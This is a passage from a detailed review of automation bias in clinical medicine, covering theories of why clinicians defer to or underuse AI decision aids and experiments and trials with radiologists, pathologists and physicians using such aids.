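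Trattner's theory, which so far rests on simulations, links this loss to how people learn. Each time people examine the evidence themselves, they learn the rule that decides the case better. They learn much less from reading a correct explanation without having tried the case, and their memory of the rule fades between uses. People check an aid less when it seems more reliable, so they get less practice. Trattner predicts that believing an aid is fallible could protect skill, even if the user never sees it make a mistake. This benefit should disappear if the task already forces everyone to check.

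A decline in the user's skill makes deference more reasonable. Suppose an aid and a radiologist each judge 90% of scans correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 scans, the radiologist's independent reading would correctly contradict the aid 90 times and wrongly contradict it 90 times, so each is equally likely to be right when they disagree. If the radiologist's accuracy falls to 80%, the reading would correctly contradict the aid 80 times and wrongly contradict it 180 times. The aid is now right in 69% of disagreements, and a radiologist who knows this should usually defer to it.

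The radiologist has also become less useful as a safeguard. An independent reading could still catch 80 errors, down from 90, but the number of false objections has doubled, and most of the objections are wrong. Checking is also less worthwhile. In the earlier example, a doctor whose checks revealed only half of the aid's errors would stop after 24 correct recommendations instead of 49.

Deskilling may be limited to the parts of a job that the aid takes over. Manzey and colleagues gave some students an aid that diagnosed faults and, once the student approved, also carried out the steps to manage them. When these students returned to manual control, they had not improved at stabilising the system, unlike students who had carried out those steps themselves. But they had improved at diagnosing faults about as much as students who had worked without an aid, perhaps because they had continued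 to verify most of the aid's diagnoses.

Trainees may never acquire the skill because, as Vaishya and Vaish point out, they lack the years of cases against which an experienced surgeon can test a recommendation. A trainee's unaided accuracy could rise every year and still end up lower than it would have been without the aid. A before-and-after comparison would miss this loss, so researchers would need to compare these trainees with similar ones who learned without the aid. A fall in experienced doctors' unaided performance is easier to detect, and Trattner cites an observational study that reports one in colonoscopy.

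### Errors, false alarms and effort reduce deference

Seeing an aid fail can make people defer to it less, even after their trust recovers. In the second life-support experiment, some students saw the aid fail at the start. Their trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they did not check less as it recovered. They opened 97.4% of the necessary readings over the session, compared with 92.0% for students who had not seen a failure. When the aid failed at the end, 4.5% of the students who had seen the earlier failure followed it, compared with 20.4% of the others.

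This strong reaction to one error can be rational. With the uniform prior, a single error among *n* recommendations doubles the expected error rate, from 1/(*n* + 2) to 2/(*n* + 2). The doctor who would have stopped checking after 49 cases now continues until at least the 99th. But the reaction can also lead to under-reliance. In *Adjust for Trust*, doctors who learned the right diagnosis after every case accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses when they reported high trust and 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at other times. Trust was not assigned at random, so other differences between the doctors or the cases may explain part of these gaps.

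Alert fatigue, in which people receive so many alerts that they begin to dismiss them, can reduce deference without any dramatic failure. If only one scan in 100 contained a clot, clot software with the accuracy given earlier would raise about nine correct flags and 139 false ones in 1,000 scans. A radiologist would soon learn that only 6% of flags are correct, but also that the software is almost never wrong when it flags nothing, since only about one in 700 unflagged scans would contain a clot. Deference could therefore shrink when the software flags a scan and grow when it doesn't, and an average over all scans would hide both changes.

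Advice also takes effort to evaluate, even when it is good. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, cite a study by Lebovitz and colleagues (2022) in which radiologists in two of three departments stopped using AI output because it was too demanding to reconcile with their own judgement. Wolczynski and colleagues ran an experiment in which 455 people made eight personal-finance decisions. One group received AI advice on every decision, while for the other group the AI offered no advice on two decisions chosen at random. The AI's advice was always appropriate, and nobody learned whether their answers were right.

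Among people who rated their own financial skill highly and whose AI always gave advice, acceptance of that advice after a poor first answer fell from 56.7% early on to 41.4% later. Among self-rated experts whose AI sometimes gave none, acceptance rose from 60.6% to 67.2%. The decline under constant advice was not statistically significant (p = 0.082) and came from a small part of the sample.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the decline to the accumulating effort of evaluating advice. Self-rated experts reported less mental burden when the AI sometimes gave no advice, but the researchers estimated the effect of this lower burden on acceptance at only 2.3 percentage points, compared with a 15-point difference in acceptance between the two groups of experts on the final two decisions. Another possible explanation is that the AI that always gave advice sometimes told people to switch from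 one good option to an equally good one, which an expert could reasonably find unhelpful. However, experts whom the AI had disagreed with more often were no less likely to accept its advice later.

The table shows what each theory predicts if the aid's accuracy and the mix of cases stay the same. The attention, learning and deskilling theories all predict that people will accept more wrong advice, so a rise alone cannot show which is responsible. A fall in unaided accuracy would point to deskilling, and a rise in errors only during busy periods would point to attention.

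| Theory | Acceptance of right advice | Acceptance of wrong advice | Unaided accuracy | Checking effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention moves elsewhere | Little change or a rise | Rises, mainly under heavy workload | No change | Falls when other tasks compete, or continues without real attention |
| Learning the aid's overall error rate | Rises if the aid is good | Rises | No change at first | Falls and may stop |
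| Learning which cases the aid gets wrong | Rises | Falls | No change | Shifts towards the cases where the aid is weak |
| Deskilling | Rises | Rises | Falls, or improves too slowly in trainees | May stay the same but finds fewer errors |
| Loss of trust after a visible error | Falls | Falls | No change | Rises, and may stay high after trust recovers |
| Alert fatigue (response to alerts only) | Falls | Falls | No change | Falls |
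| Cost of evaluating advice | Falls | Falls | No change | Falls, as people return to their own first judgement |

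## Experiments that give clinicians wrong advice

How far deference can grow depends on how high it starts. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to measure clinicians' starting level of deference by deliberately giving them wrong advice. In the doctoral thesis *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, Goddard (2012) screened nearly 14,000 papers for evidence of how people respond to automated advice. Of the 74 studies that qualified, 30 were in healthcare. The decision aids in those 30 mainly marked suspicious areas on medical images or interpreted electrocardiograms, which trace the heart's electrical activity.

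Four of the studies that Goddard reviewed counted negative consultations, in which a clinician changes a right answer to a wrong one after consulting a system, and found them in 6% to 11% of cases. In one of these studies, clinicians answered 29% of questions correctly before consulting the system and 50% afterwards, but 7% of cases were negative consultations, so they gave up about a quarter of their initially right answers. None of the four studies controlled for how often clinicians change their answers without advice, so the advice may not explain all of these changes.

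Goddard also pooled four experiments that did have a control group. In three of them, clinicians read electrocardiograms with or without a computer's wrong interpretation. In the fourth, nurses looked for mistakes in drug orders that were either computer-generated or handwritten. Clinicians made the corresponding error in 231 of 427 cases (54%) with the faulty computer output and in 172 of 407 (42%) without it. Overall, faulty output raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). Rosbach and colleagues credit the 26% figure to a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, but Goddard's thesis already contains it and the underlying counts.

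The 42% matters as much as the 26% because most of the clinicians who appeared to follow the computer would have made the same mistake without it. The faulty output accounts for only about 12 of the 54 percentage points.

Goddard then ran an experiment with 26 general practitioners, who each wrote prescriptions for 20 imaginary patients before and after seeing advice that was wrong 30% of the time. The share of correct prescriptions rose from 50.4% to 58.3%, but doctors replaced a right prescription with a wrong one in 5.2% of all cases, or about 27 of 520. Only 156 of the 520 cases came with wrong advice. If about half of the first prescriptions in those 156 cases were right, as in the whole experiment, the doctors abandoned about a third of the right answers that the advice contradicted.

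### Mammograms

Dratsch and colleagues reported a much larger effect in 2023. As RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* describes, 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to the categories of BI-RADS, the standard system for describing breast images, which helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

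| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures show that wrong suggestions can sway radiologists at every level, but the drop from one column to the next overstates the harm. The mammograms with correct suggestions were different from those with wrong ones, and the radiologists read neither set unaided.

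In Hedman and colleagues' Swedish eardrum experiment, participants using the invented AI diagnosed 83% of the pictures correctly when its suggestion was right and 25% when it was wrong, a gap of 58 points. Without the AI, the same participants had diagnosed 67% of the first set of pictures correctly and 41% of the second. Right advice therefore raised accuracy by 16 points and wrong advice lowered it by 16, while the other 26 points of the gap were present before participants saw any advice.

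*Automation bias in action*, a 2026 breast-screening study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, did include unaided readings. Ten specialists from Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided. Six weeks later they read them again with a commercial AI tool that outlined suspicious areas and scored them from 0 to 100. Eye-tracking cameras followed their gaze. The tool had made mistakes on nearly half the test set, missing the cancer in 14 cases and marking something harmless in another 14.

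The two kinds of mistake had opposite effects on accuracy. According to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, the median reader working alone caught 71% of the cancers that the tool missed, but only 39% when using the tool. Of the healthy mammograms that the tool wrongly marked, the median reader correctly cleared 21% alone and 39% with the tool.

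One possible reason the false alarms helped is that a mark directs the reader to a particular spot, which an expert can then dismiss. Goddard cites a 2001 study in which readers found a computer's false marks easy to disregard because the marks differed from human mistakes. The lack of marks elsewhere on the image, or a low score, may also have reassured readers about shadows that would otherwise have worried them. On one healthy mammogram, for example, the tool marked three areas but scored none of them above 35. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it when working alone, but only two did so with the tool.

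If that explanation is right, the same reassurance that prevented false alarms also caused missed cancers. But every reader did the unaided round first, and in both sets of cases readers were less inclined to report a problem in the second round, six weeks later. Anything else that made them less willing to recall women by then would have produced the same pattern.

The eye-tracking data give some support to the idea that readers searched less because the tool flagged nothing. On the cancers the tool missed, readers' eyes settled on 0.44 points per second with the tool and 0.47 without it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers' interpretation that readers put less effort into searching and paused less. But the number of points per second fell by only 6%, while the detection rate nearly halved. Readers probably looked at some of these cancers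 and decided they were harmless, much as the students at the simulated life-support system opened the right readings without taking them in.

The form of the advice may explain why wrong suggestions misled the radiologists in the BI-RADS experiment while false marks did little harm here. Sánchez proposes that a mark is easy to check because the doctor only has to inspect one area, whereas checking a conclusion can take as much reasoning as reaching it independently. No experiment that Sánchez reviewed directly compared marks with conclusions.

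### Pathology and time pressure

Most of these aids offered a choice between categories, but pathologists often have to estimate a quantity. In the tumour-cell experiment, Rosbach and colleagues used a working AI model whose estimates were accurate for about half the images and clearly wrong for the rest. The 28 experts' average error fell from about 14 to 12 percentage points when they saw the model's estimates.

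The AI's advice improved the average estimate but was less helpful at the 25% threshold for genetic testing. In 67 of 560 assessments, experts initially disagreed with the AI about which side of the threshold a sample was on, then switched to the AI's answer. The switch was right 29 times and wrong 38 times. If a pathologist overestimates the share of tumour cells, the genetic test may miss a mutation, and the patient could get the wrong treatment.

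Rosbach and colleagues also put a ten-second countdown on half of the images. The attention theory predicts that people will accept more wrong advice when they are busy, but there were 19 negative consultations with the countdown and 19 without it. The experts did give the AI's figure more weight under time pressure (0.48 in the regression, up from 0.41).

When wrong advice did mislead experts, their estimates were off by an average of 28 points under time pressure and 19 points without it. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as a sign that time pressure worsens automation bias. But with only 19 cases in each condition, the difference is less than one and a half times its standard error, even if one treats every case as independent. A countdown also poorly imitates a busy day, when the pressure comes from a long queue and a doctor can decide which cases deserve more time. Goddard had planned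 to test time pressure too, but dropped it because too few general practitioners took part.

There is better evidence that advice reduces checking. Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi had medical students prescribe drugs with and without decision support, and recorded how long they viewed the information needed to check that a prescription was safe. Students checked less when they had decision support. When the support was wrong, those who checked less made more prescribing errors. Automation bias would be expected to produce this pattern, but the students chose how much to check, so weaker students may have both checked less and made more errors.

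### Chatbots and physicians trained to use them

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on using language models and evaluating their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual reference sources. Twenty-two physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other 22, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

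Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence offered for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group given unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and the group given recommendations with errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

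The researchers planted the errors, so these figures measure how physicians respond to bad advice, not how often ChatGPT gives it. The figures are also averages over all six cases, only three of which had altered recommendations. If the two groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, the second group scored about 28 points lower on the altered ones. The gap was probably even larger for physicians who read the bad advice, since NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research, reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot.

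The trial shows that 20 hours of training was not enough to protect these physicians from a chatbot's bad advice, even when they were free to ignore it. It does not show that training is useless. As Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course, and untrained physicians might have done even worse. The trial also cannot show that bad advice left physicians worse off than no advice, because both groups had access to a chatbot.

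### When physicians see the outcomes

In practice, doctors can also learn from what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether this would help them notice that an aid was useless. In two experiments, 223 physicians treated imaginary patients with a fictional disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the 60 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive, but the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether that patient recovered.

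In the first experiment, which had 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% recovered without it. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and to 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness, on a scale from 0 to 100, at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, the difference between the two recovery rates.

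The physicians' own decisions had made the labels look accurate. They treated more of the supposedly sensitive patients, so about 65% of that group recovered, compared with about 48% of the other group. To notice that the labels were wrong, a physician had to compare the treated patients in each group, who recovered equally often. A real risk score can seem more accurate than it is for the same reason whenever staff act on it.

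The 118 physicians in the second experiment did not have this excuse. The drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still treated 78% of the supposedly sensitive patients and 37% of the others, and rated the drug's effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second. On average they left about 19 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated, so they had many chances to notice that most people recovered without the drug.

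Part of this error has little to do with AI, because people often credit a treatment when most patients recover. The rating of 47 for patients whom the AI had called less sensitive is probably an example. The 20-point gap between the two ratings is better evidence of the labels' influence. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been reasonable, since the physicians knew nothing else about the disease. The researchers also relied on an online survey platform and on participants' own statements that they were doctors.

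In the first experiment, physicians who rated the AI as more reliable did not follow its labels more closely, which is another reason not to measure deference with trust questionnaires. The results also qualify the learning theory. The students who discussed puzzles with a chatbot could learn the right answer after each conversation, but physicians rarely get such clear feedback. A patient who recovers might have recovered anyway, and no single case in these experiments could have shown that the labels were wrong.

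### Attempts to reduce the effect

A simple remedy is to warn people. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute ran three experiments set in a medical context. In the first, they told participants either the AI's accuracy or its risk of error. The two figures contain the same information, but stressing the risk of error did more to limit the AI's influence. A general warning could also make people reject good advice, since it does not tell them which recommendations are wrong.

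*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of a more specific warning. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. One group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, and a rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. The researchers derived the rating and light from the average judgement of three other language models. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

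However, the traffic light is itself a decision aid. A physician who rejects a recommendation because the light is red may be deferring to three models instead of one. This works as long as the other models catch the error. They should be good at catching errors that a researcher has planted, but they may be much worse at catching mistakes that language models tend to share. If they miss one, a green light would make the wrong advice more convincing. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it cannot show which of them helped.

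Another approach, which computer scientists call selective prediction, is to hide advice that is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians read the records of hospital patients who were struggling to breathe and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of the three. After three cases without AI, each clinician saw six more with an AI score for each condition. For about half of the clinicians, the researchers replaced the wrong scores with a message that the model was deferring to the clinician.

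The results below cover only the conditions for which the researchers had judged the AI's score potentially harmful.

| | No AI | Harmful scores shown | Harmful scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores eliminated almost all of the extra unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still missed as many conditions as when they saw the wrong scores, and more than they had without any AI. This happened even though nothing on the screen indicated that the patient was well. Jabbour and colleagues had also required clinicians to confirm that the message gave no information about whether the patient had the condition.

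The clinicians may have taken the message as reassurance anyway, as the mammogram readers seem to have done when the tool marked nothing. Or the scores still on the screen may have drawn their attention. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure has an explanation for the patient's breathlessness and may stop looking for pneumonia. In either case, a clinician who knows that an aid has withheld its advice may not behave like one who has no aid. A hospital that hid some outputs to measure unaided performance could run into the same problem.

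Real systems would probably do worse at choosing which advice to withhold. Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to identify and withhold the wrong scores, along with a few correct ones, which made up about 11% of those withheld. A hospital's software would have to rely on its own uncertainty, so it would show some confident mistakes and might hide much more good advice. The evidence of benefit is also tentative. The researchers tested each kind of AI assistance against no AI, but did not directly test the five-point gain from withholding the wrong scores.

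Explanations meant to help people judge an AI's advice can make them follow it more whether it is right or wrong, much like the richer display in the used-car experiment. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (DHInsights, 2026), an article in the health-technology press, describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which primary care physicians and members of the public diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. Some saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw a language model's explanation. When the AI was right, explanations improved the public's accuracy by 13.4%, more than the prediction alone did. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1% with an explanation and by 14.6% without one.

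Physicians were harder to persuade when an explanation conflicted with their own judgement. AI assistance improved their accuracy by 17.7% with explanations and by 25.8% without them, but the difference was not statistically significant. Explanations did make physicians' confidence a better indicator of whether they were right. A persuasive but wrong explanation therefore seems most dangerous when given to people who lack the knowledge to challenge it, who in a hospital could include trainees or doctors working outside their specialty.

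Dratsch and colleagues suggest making users feel accountable for their decisions, but the evidence for this is mixed. Goddard cites two studies in which holding people accountable reduced automation bias and a third in which it made no difference, although people who already felt accountable made fewer errors. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes an experiment on hiring decisions in which emphasising users' responsibility did not help. Changing how advice is displayed may be easier. Goddard cites a 2003 experiment in which clinicians were more likely to follow wrong advice when the screen displayed it prominently.

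### Whether experience protects

Experienced clinicians usually have more knowledge to help them spot bad advice, but studies disagree on how much this helps. In the BI-RADS experiment it seemed to help a great deal. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced. But the experiment had no unaided readings, so we cannot tell whether they resisted the suggestions better or were better at reading those mammograms.

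The eardrum experiment can separate the two. The figures below are for the three pictures on which the AI was wrong.

| Clinical experience | Correct without AI | Correct with wrong AI advice | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | 18 |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| 6–10 years | 42% | 27% | 15 |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 20 |

The most experienced doctors did best with the wrong advice because they knew more at the start, but their accuracy also fell by the most points. Students lost a larger proportion of their accuracy, about half, compared with just over a third for the most experienced doctors. Hedman and colleagues conclude from the ratio of overturned to kept diagnoses that less experienced participants were more often misled. The ratio was 0.9 for the most experienced doctors and 1.2 for the least experienced, so even the most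 experienced abandoned almost half of their correct diagnoses when the AI contradicted them.

Participants at all levels also did not notice that they were doing worse. On the three pictures with wrong advice, their average confidence was 3.2 out of 6 both before and after they saw the AI's suggestion.

Experience can also make people defer less without making them better at telling good advice from bad. In the pathology experiment, reliance on the AI fell by 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1, with each step up in experience (under 5 years, 5–10, 10–15 and over 15). But this measure combines reliance on good and bad advice, and only two of the 28 experts had less than five years' experience. Goddard similarly found that less experienced general practitioners changed their prescriptions more often but did not have a higher rate of changes from right to wrong, although there were too few of those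 changes to rule out a difference.

Among the clinicians treating breathless patients, wrong AI scores lowered accuracy by 10 points for physicians and by 18 for nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have shorter medical training. When the AI withheld its scores, the rate of missed conditions was 2 points higher than without AI for clinicians who had used a decision aid before, and 13 points higher for those who had not. Jabbour and colleagues did not design the study to compare these groups, and the clinicians who had used an aid were older and more likely to be physicians.

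Years in a profession and years with a particular aid may have opposite effects. Goddard cites a 2005 study in which people with more experience of a specific system monitored it less well, apparently because they had become used to it. None of the newer experiments varied how long clinicians had used the aid being tested.

### What the designs can show

Wrong advice was far more common in most of these experiments than it should be in a clinic. It made up 14% of suggestions in the eardrum experiment, 30% in the BI-RADS test set and half of the recommendations given to the misled chatbot users. This inflates the total harm. In the eardrum experiment, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 16 points on 14% of the pictures, or about 2.3 extra errors per 100 diagnoses. If an aid were wrong only 3% of the time and doctors responded in the same way, there would be about 0.5 extra errors per 100.

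An accurate aid can do much more good than harm even if automation bias remains. In a 2023 experiment that BrainFacts describes, 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans, and AI assistance raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, which is about 9 fewer errors per 100 readings. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining errors, or fewer than 2 per 100 readings, to automation bias.

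But doctors might respond differently to a better aid. Someone who spots one planted error may become suspicious of all later advice, and doctors have many chances to spot one in an experiment where half of the advice is wrong. They have little reason for suspicion when an aid is almost always right. Hall quotes the breast radiologist Paola Clauser, who argues that even experienced radiologists who are used to an aid performing well may overlook changes after a software update. The experiments could therefore overstate how often wrong advice causes harm but understate how readily doctors accept it when it appears.

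Planted errors may also differ from real ones. Researchers can make them obvious or subtle, which can influence the result. A real aid is more likely to fail on blurred images or unusual patients, which are often difficult for doctors too. Doctors might accept more of the aid's mistakes in these cases, but they would also have made more of those mistakes without it.

A wrong answer could not harm a patient in these experiments, which may have made participants less careful than they would be at work. They also had fewer ways to check their answers. A family doctor who is unsure about an eardrum can examine the child again, test how the eardrum moves or ask a colleague, whereas participants had one picture and 30 seconds. On the other hand, they did not have the distractions of a full waiting room or a ringing phone. It is hard to say which difference matters most, so the results do not reliably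 indicate error rates on a ward.

Some of the effect may not be specific to automation. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice impaired physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. The errors are no less harmful for that, but an experiment needs human advice as a comparison to measure how much of the deference is due to the machine.

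The main limitation of these experiments is that they are too short to show whether automation bias grows. The radiologists in the BI-RADS experiment saw ten correct suggestions before the test began, and the physicians treating the fictional disease saw 60 patients. The mammogram readers had little experience with the AI tool. The experiments with two rounds, held weeks apart, used AI in only one round. A doctor who accepts a third of an aid's wrong advice on the first day might accept half of it a year later, or hardly any.

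## Trials of augmentation and replacement

The experiments with planted errors show that bad advice misleads clinicians, but a hospital cannot use them to decide whether to rely on the person, the aid or both. To inform that decision, researchers have to compare the person alone, the aid alone and the two together.

People who favour augmentation expect a clinician and software together to outperform either alone. A radiologist knows things the software doesn't, such as why the patient came in, and should catch software mistakes that no colleague would make. People who favour replacement doubt this happens in practice. A reviewer who accepts nearly everything adds little except cost, and one who keeps overruling more accurate software harms patients. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that we should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within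 five years. In a more moderate version of replacement, software decides some cases alone and people decide the rest alone.

These claims are about who makes the fewest harmful mistakes, but there are other reasons to keep a person in charge. Patients may want a doctor they can question, or may not have consented to a diagnosis by software alone, and a court may need to know who is liable. Sánchez points out that an identifiable licensed clinician is accountable for an unaided decision, whereas accountability for a decision aid is spread across its developers, the hospital and the user. These reasons could justify keeping a reviewer even if the aid were more accurate, but they aren't evidence that the reviewer makes care safer.

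### When a reviewer adds accuracy

A trial that compares a reviewer's results with and without an aid can show a large improvement even when the reviewer makes the aid's results slightly worse. Suppose an aid is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer corrects 40 of its 100 errors but also overturns 45 of its 900 right recommendations. Together they get 895 cases right, five fewer than the aid would alone. If the reviewer gets 800 right without help, the trial would show a gain of 95 cases but would not show the five lost by adding the reviewer to the aid.

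If the aid is right in a share *p* of cases, the reviewer changes its accuracy by

(1 − *p*) × (share of errors corrected) − *p* × (share of right recommendations overturned).

The reviewer in the example corrects 40% of errors and overturns 5% of right recommendations, a ratio of eight to one. If the aid is right 90% of the time, the ratio has to exceed nine to one for review to reduce the number of errors. If the aid is right 99% of the time, the ratio has to exceed 99 to one, and the same reviewer would correct four errors per 1,000 cases while introducing about 50. A reviewer therefore has to be more selective when the aid is more accurate. The seriousness of the errors also matters. With the 90% aid, the reviewer would correct 40 errors per 1,000 cases and introduce 45, which would easily be justified if the 40 were missed clots and the 45 were unnecessary follow-up scans.

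The Swedish eardrum experiment shows how much accuracy people can lose by rejecting good advice. Participants made the wrong final diagnosis 1,030 times when the AI's suggestion was right, and the right diagnosis 192 times when its suggestion was wrong. The experiment used an invented AI whose accuracy the researchers had set, so the results can't show whether a real product would beat a doctor.

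### Radiologists who underused good advice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested a real algorithm with 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists estimated the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays, sometimes with the AI's probability, the patient's clinical history, or both, and sometimes with neither. The reference standard was the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

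The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. This supports part of the case for augmentation, because the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that someone who properly combined this information with the AI's predictions would have been more accurate than the AI alone.

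The flat average concealed gains and losses. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source:

log(final odds) = 0.88 × log(own odds) + 0.26 × log(strength of the AI's evidence)

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's output is if the patient has the condition than if not. If the two sources were independent, both weights should be 1. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20% (odds of 1 to 4), and the AI's output is 16 times more likely in patients who have it than in those who don't. With both weights at 1, the odds should rise to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist's estimate rises only to 38%.

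The radiologists' second mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as independent evidence, even though it was based on the same X-ray they had examined. An AI estimate of 30% may look like a warning if few patients have the condition, but it could be reassuring if the radiologist already found the X-ray suspicious. When the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their own estimates on average, although Agarwal and colleagues calculated that they should have lowered them.

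Underweighting alone would only have limited the AI's benefit, but ignoring the overlap could make the AI harmful. In about a quarter of readings, the model predicted that the AI would help even someone who ignored the overlap. The average error fell by 9.5 percentage points in those readings but rose by 3 to 4 points in the rest, which almost cancelled the gain.

Agarwal and colleagues call the underweighting "automation neglect" and use "automation bias" for giving the AI too much weight. Their definition of automation bias concerns the final estimate, so it doesn't capture whether a radiologist searched the image less carefully. Radiologists took about 4% longer with the AI, which doesn't suggest they were hurrying. Accuracy improved with the AI for 48% of the radiologists, and neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit.

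*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people update their beliefs after AI recommendations, also found that participants gave the AI too little weight. These results are compatible with the experiments in which wrong advice misled doctors, because someone who is poor at telling good advice from bad can reject too much good advice and accept too much bad advice. Experiments with planted errors reveal how often people accept bad advice. Results averaged over an accurate aid's real predictions mainly reveal how often people reject good advice, because most of those predictions are correct.

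Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, found under-reliance in a task with a firmer reference standard. Eight radiologists looked for prostate cancer on 75 MRI scans, and biopsies had established the right answers. The radiologists recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's prediction and then made a final decision. They did better with the AI's help than without it, but worse than the AI alone.

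At least a month later, the radiologists received a report on their own accuracy, the AI's accuracy and how often they had been right to change their minds. They then read 100 scans with the AI's prediction shown from the start. They followed the AI more often, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Chen and colleagues introduced the feedback and the earlier display together, so their effects cannot be separated. With only eight radiologists, the study could also have been too small to detect a modest improvement.

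The one arrangement in which people and AI beat the AI alone was a majority vote among radiologists who had each used it. Voting can cancel out individual mistakes, including the occasional bad decision to overrule the AI. But a hospital would rarely have enough radiologists for several to read every scan.

### Physicians with chatbots

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 trial in which 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Graders scored the answers on much the same points as in the later trial in Pakistan. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, which is the best-known result for replacement in medical reasoning.

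GPT-4 had some advantages in that comparison. The researchers had refined the instructions they gave it, whereas physicians had to write their own. The cases also came as finished summaries, so nobody had to examine a patient or decide what to ask. The estimate of GPT-4's lead over physicians working without it was imprecise, at 16 percentage points with a confidence interval from 2 to 30. The trial is now mainly of historical interest, because current models are much stronger.

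A newer study found that a language model helped physicians considerably but left a large gap. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, asked 250 physicians at 98 Chinese institutions to write treatment plans for difficult cases. Each physician wrote three plans unaided, three with a search tool and three with an AI system that used the same medical knowledge base. The score, from 0 to 100, measured how fully a plan met requirements that senior specialists had set for that case.

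Physicians averaged 53 points unaided, 61 with the search tool and 66 with the AI system. More than half of the improvement came with the search tool, which gave access to the knowledge base without the system's proposed strategies. On the same cases, the system's plans scored 19 points higher than those of the physicians using it. Its plans were also shorter, so greater length does not explain their higher scores.

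Even so, the score may favour the system, because it rewards plans that spell out alternatives and when to switch between them, and an experienced physician might leave some of these unsaid. Some of the researchers worked for the system's developer, and no patient was treated according to the plans. The study does show that physicians with the system's help still left out much of what the specialists wanted and the system could supply.

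### Results across many experiments

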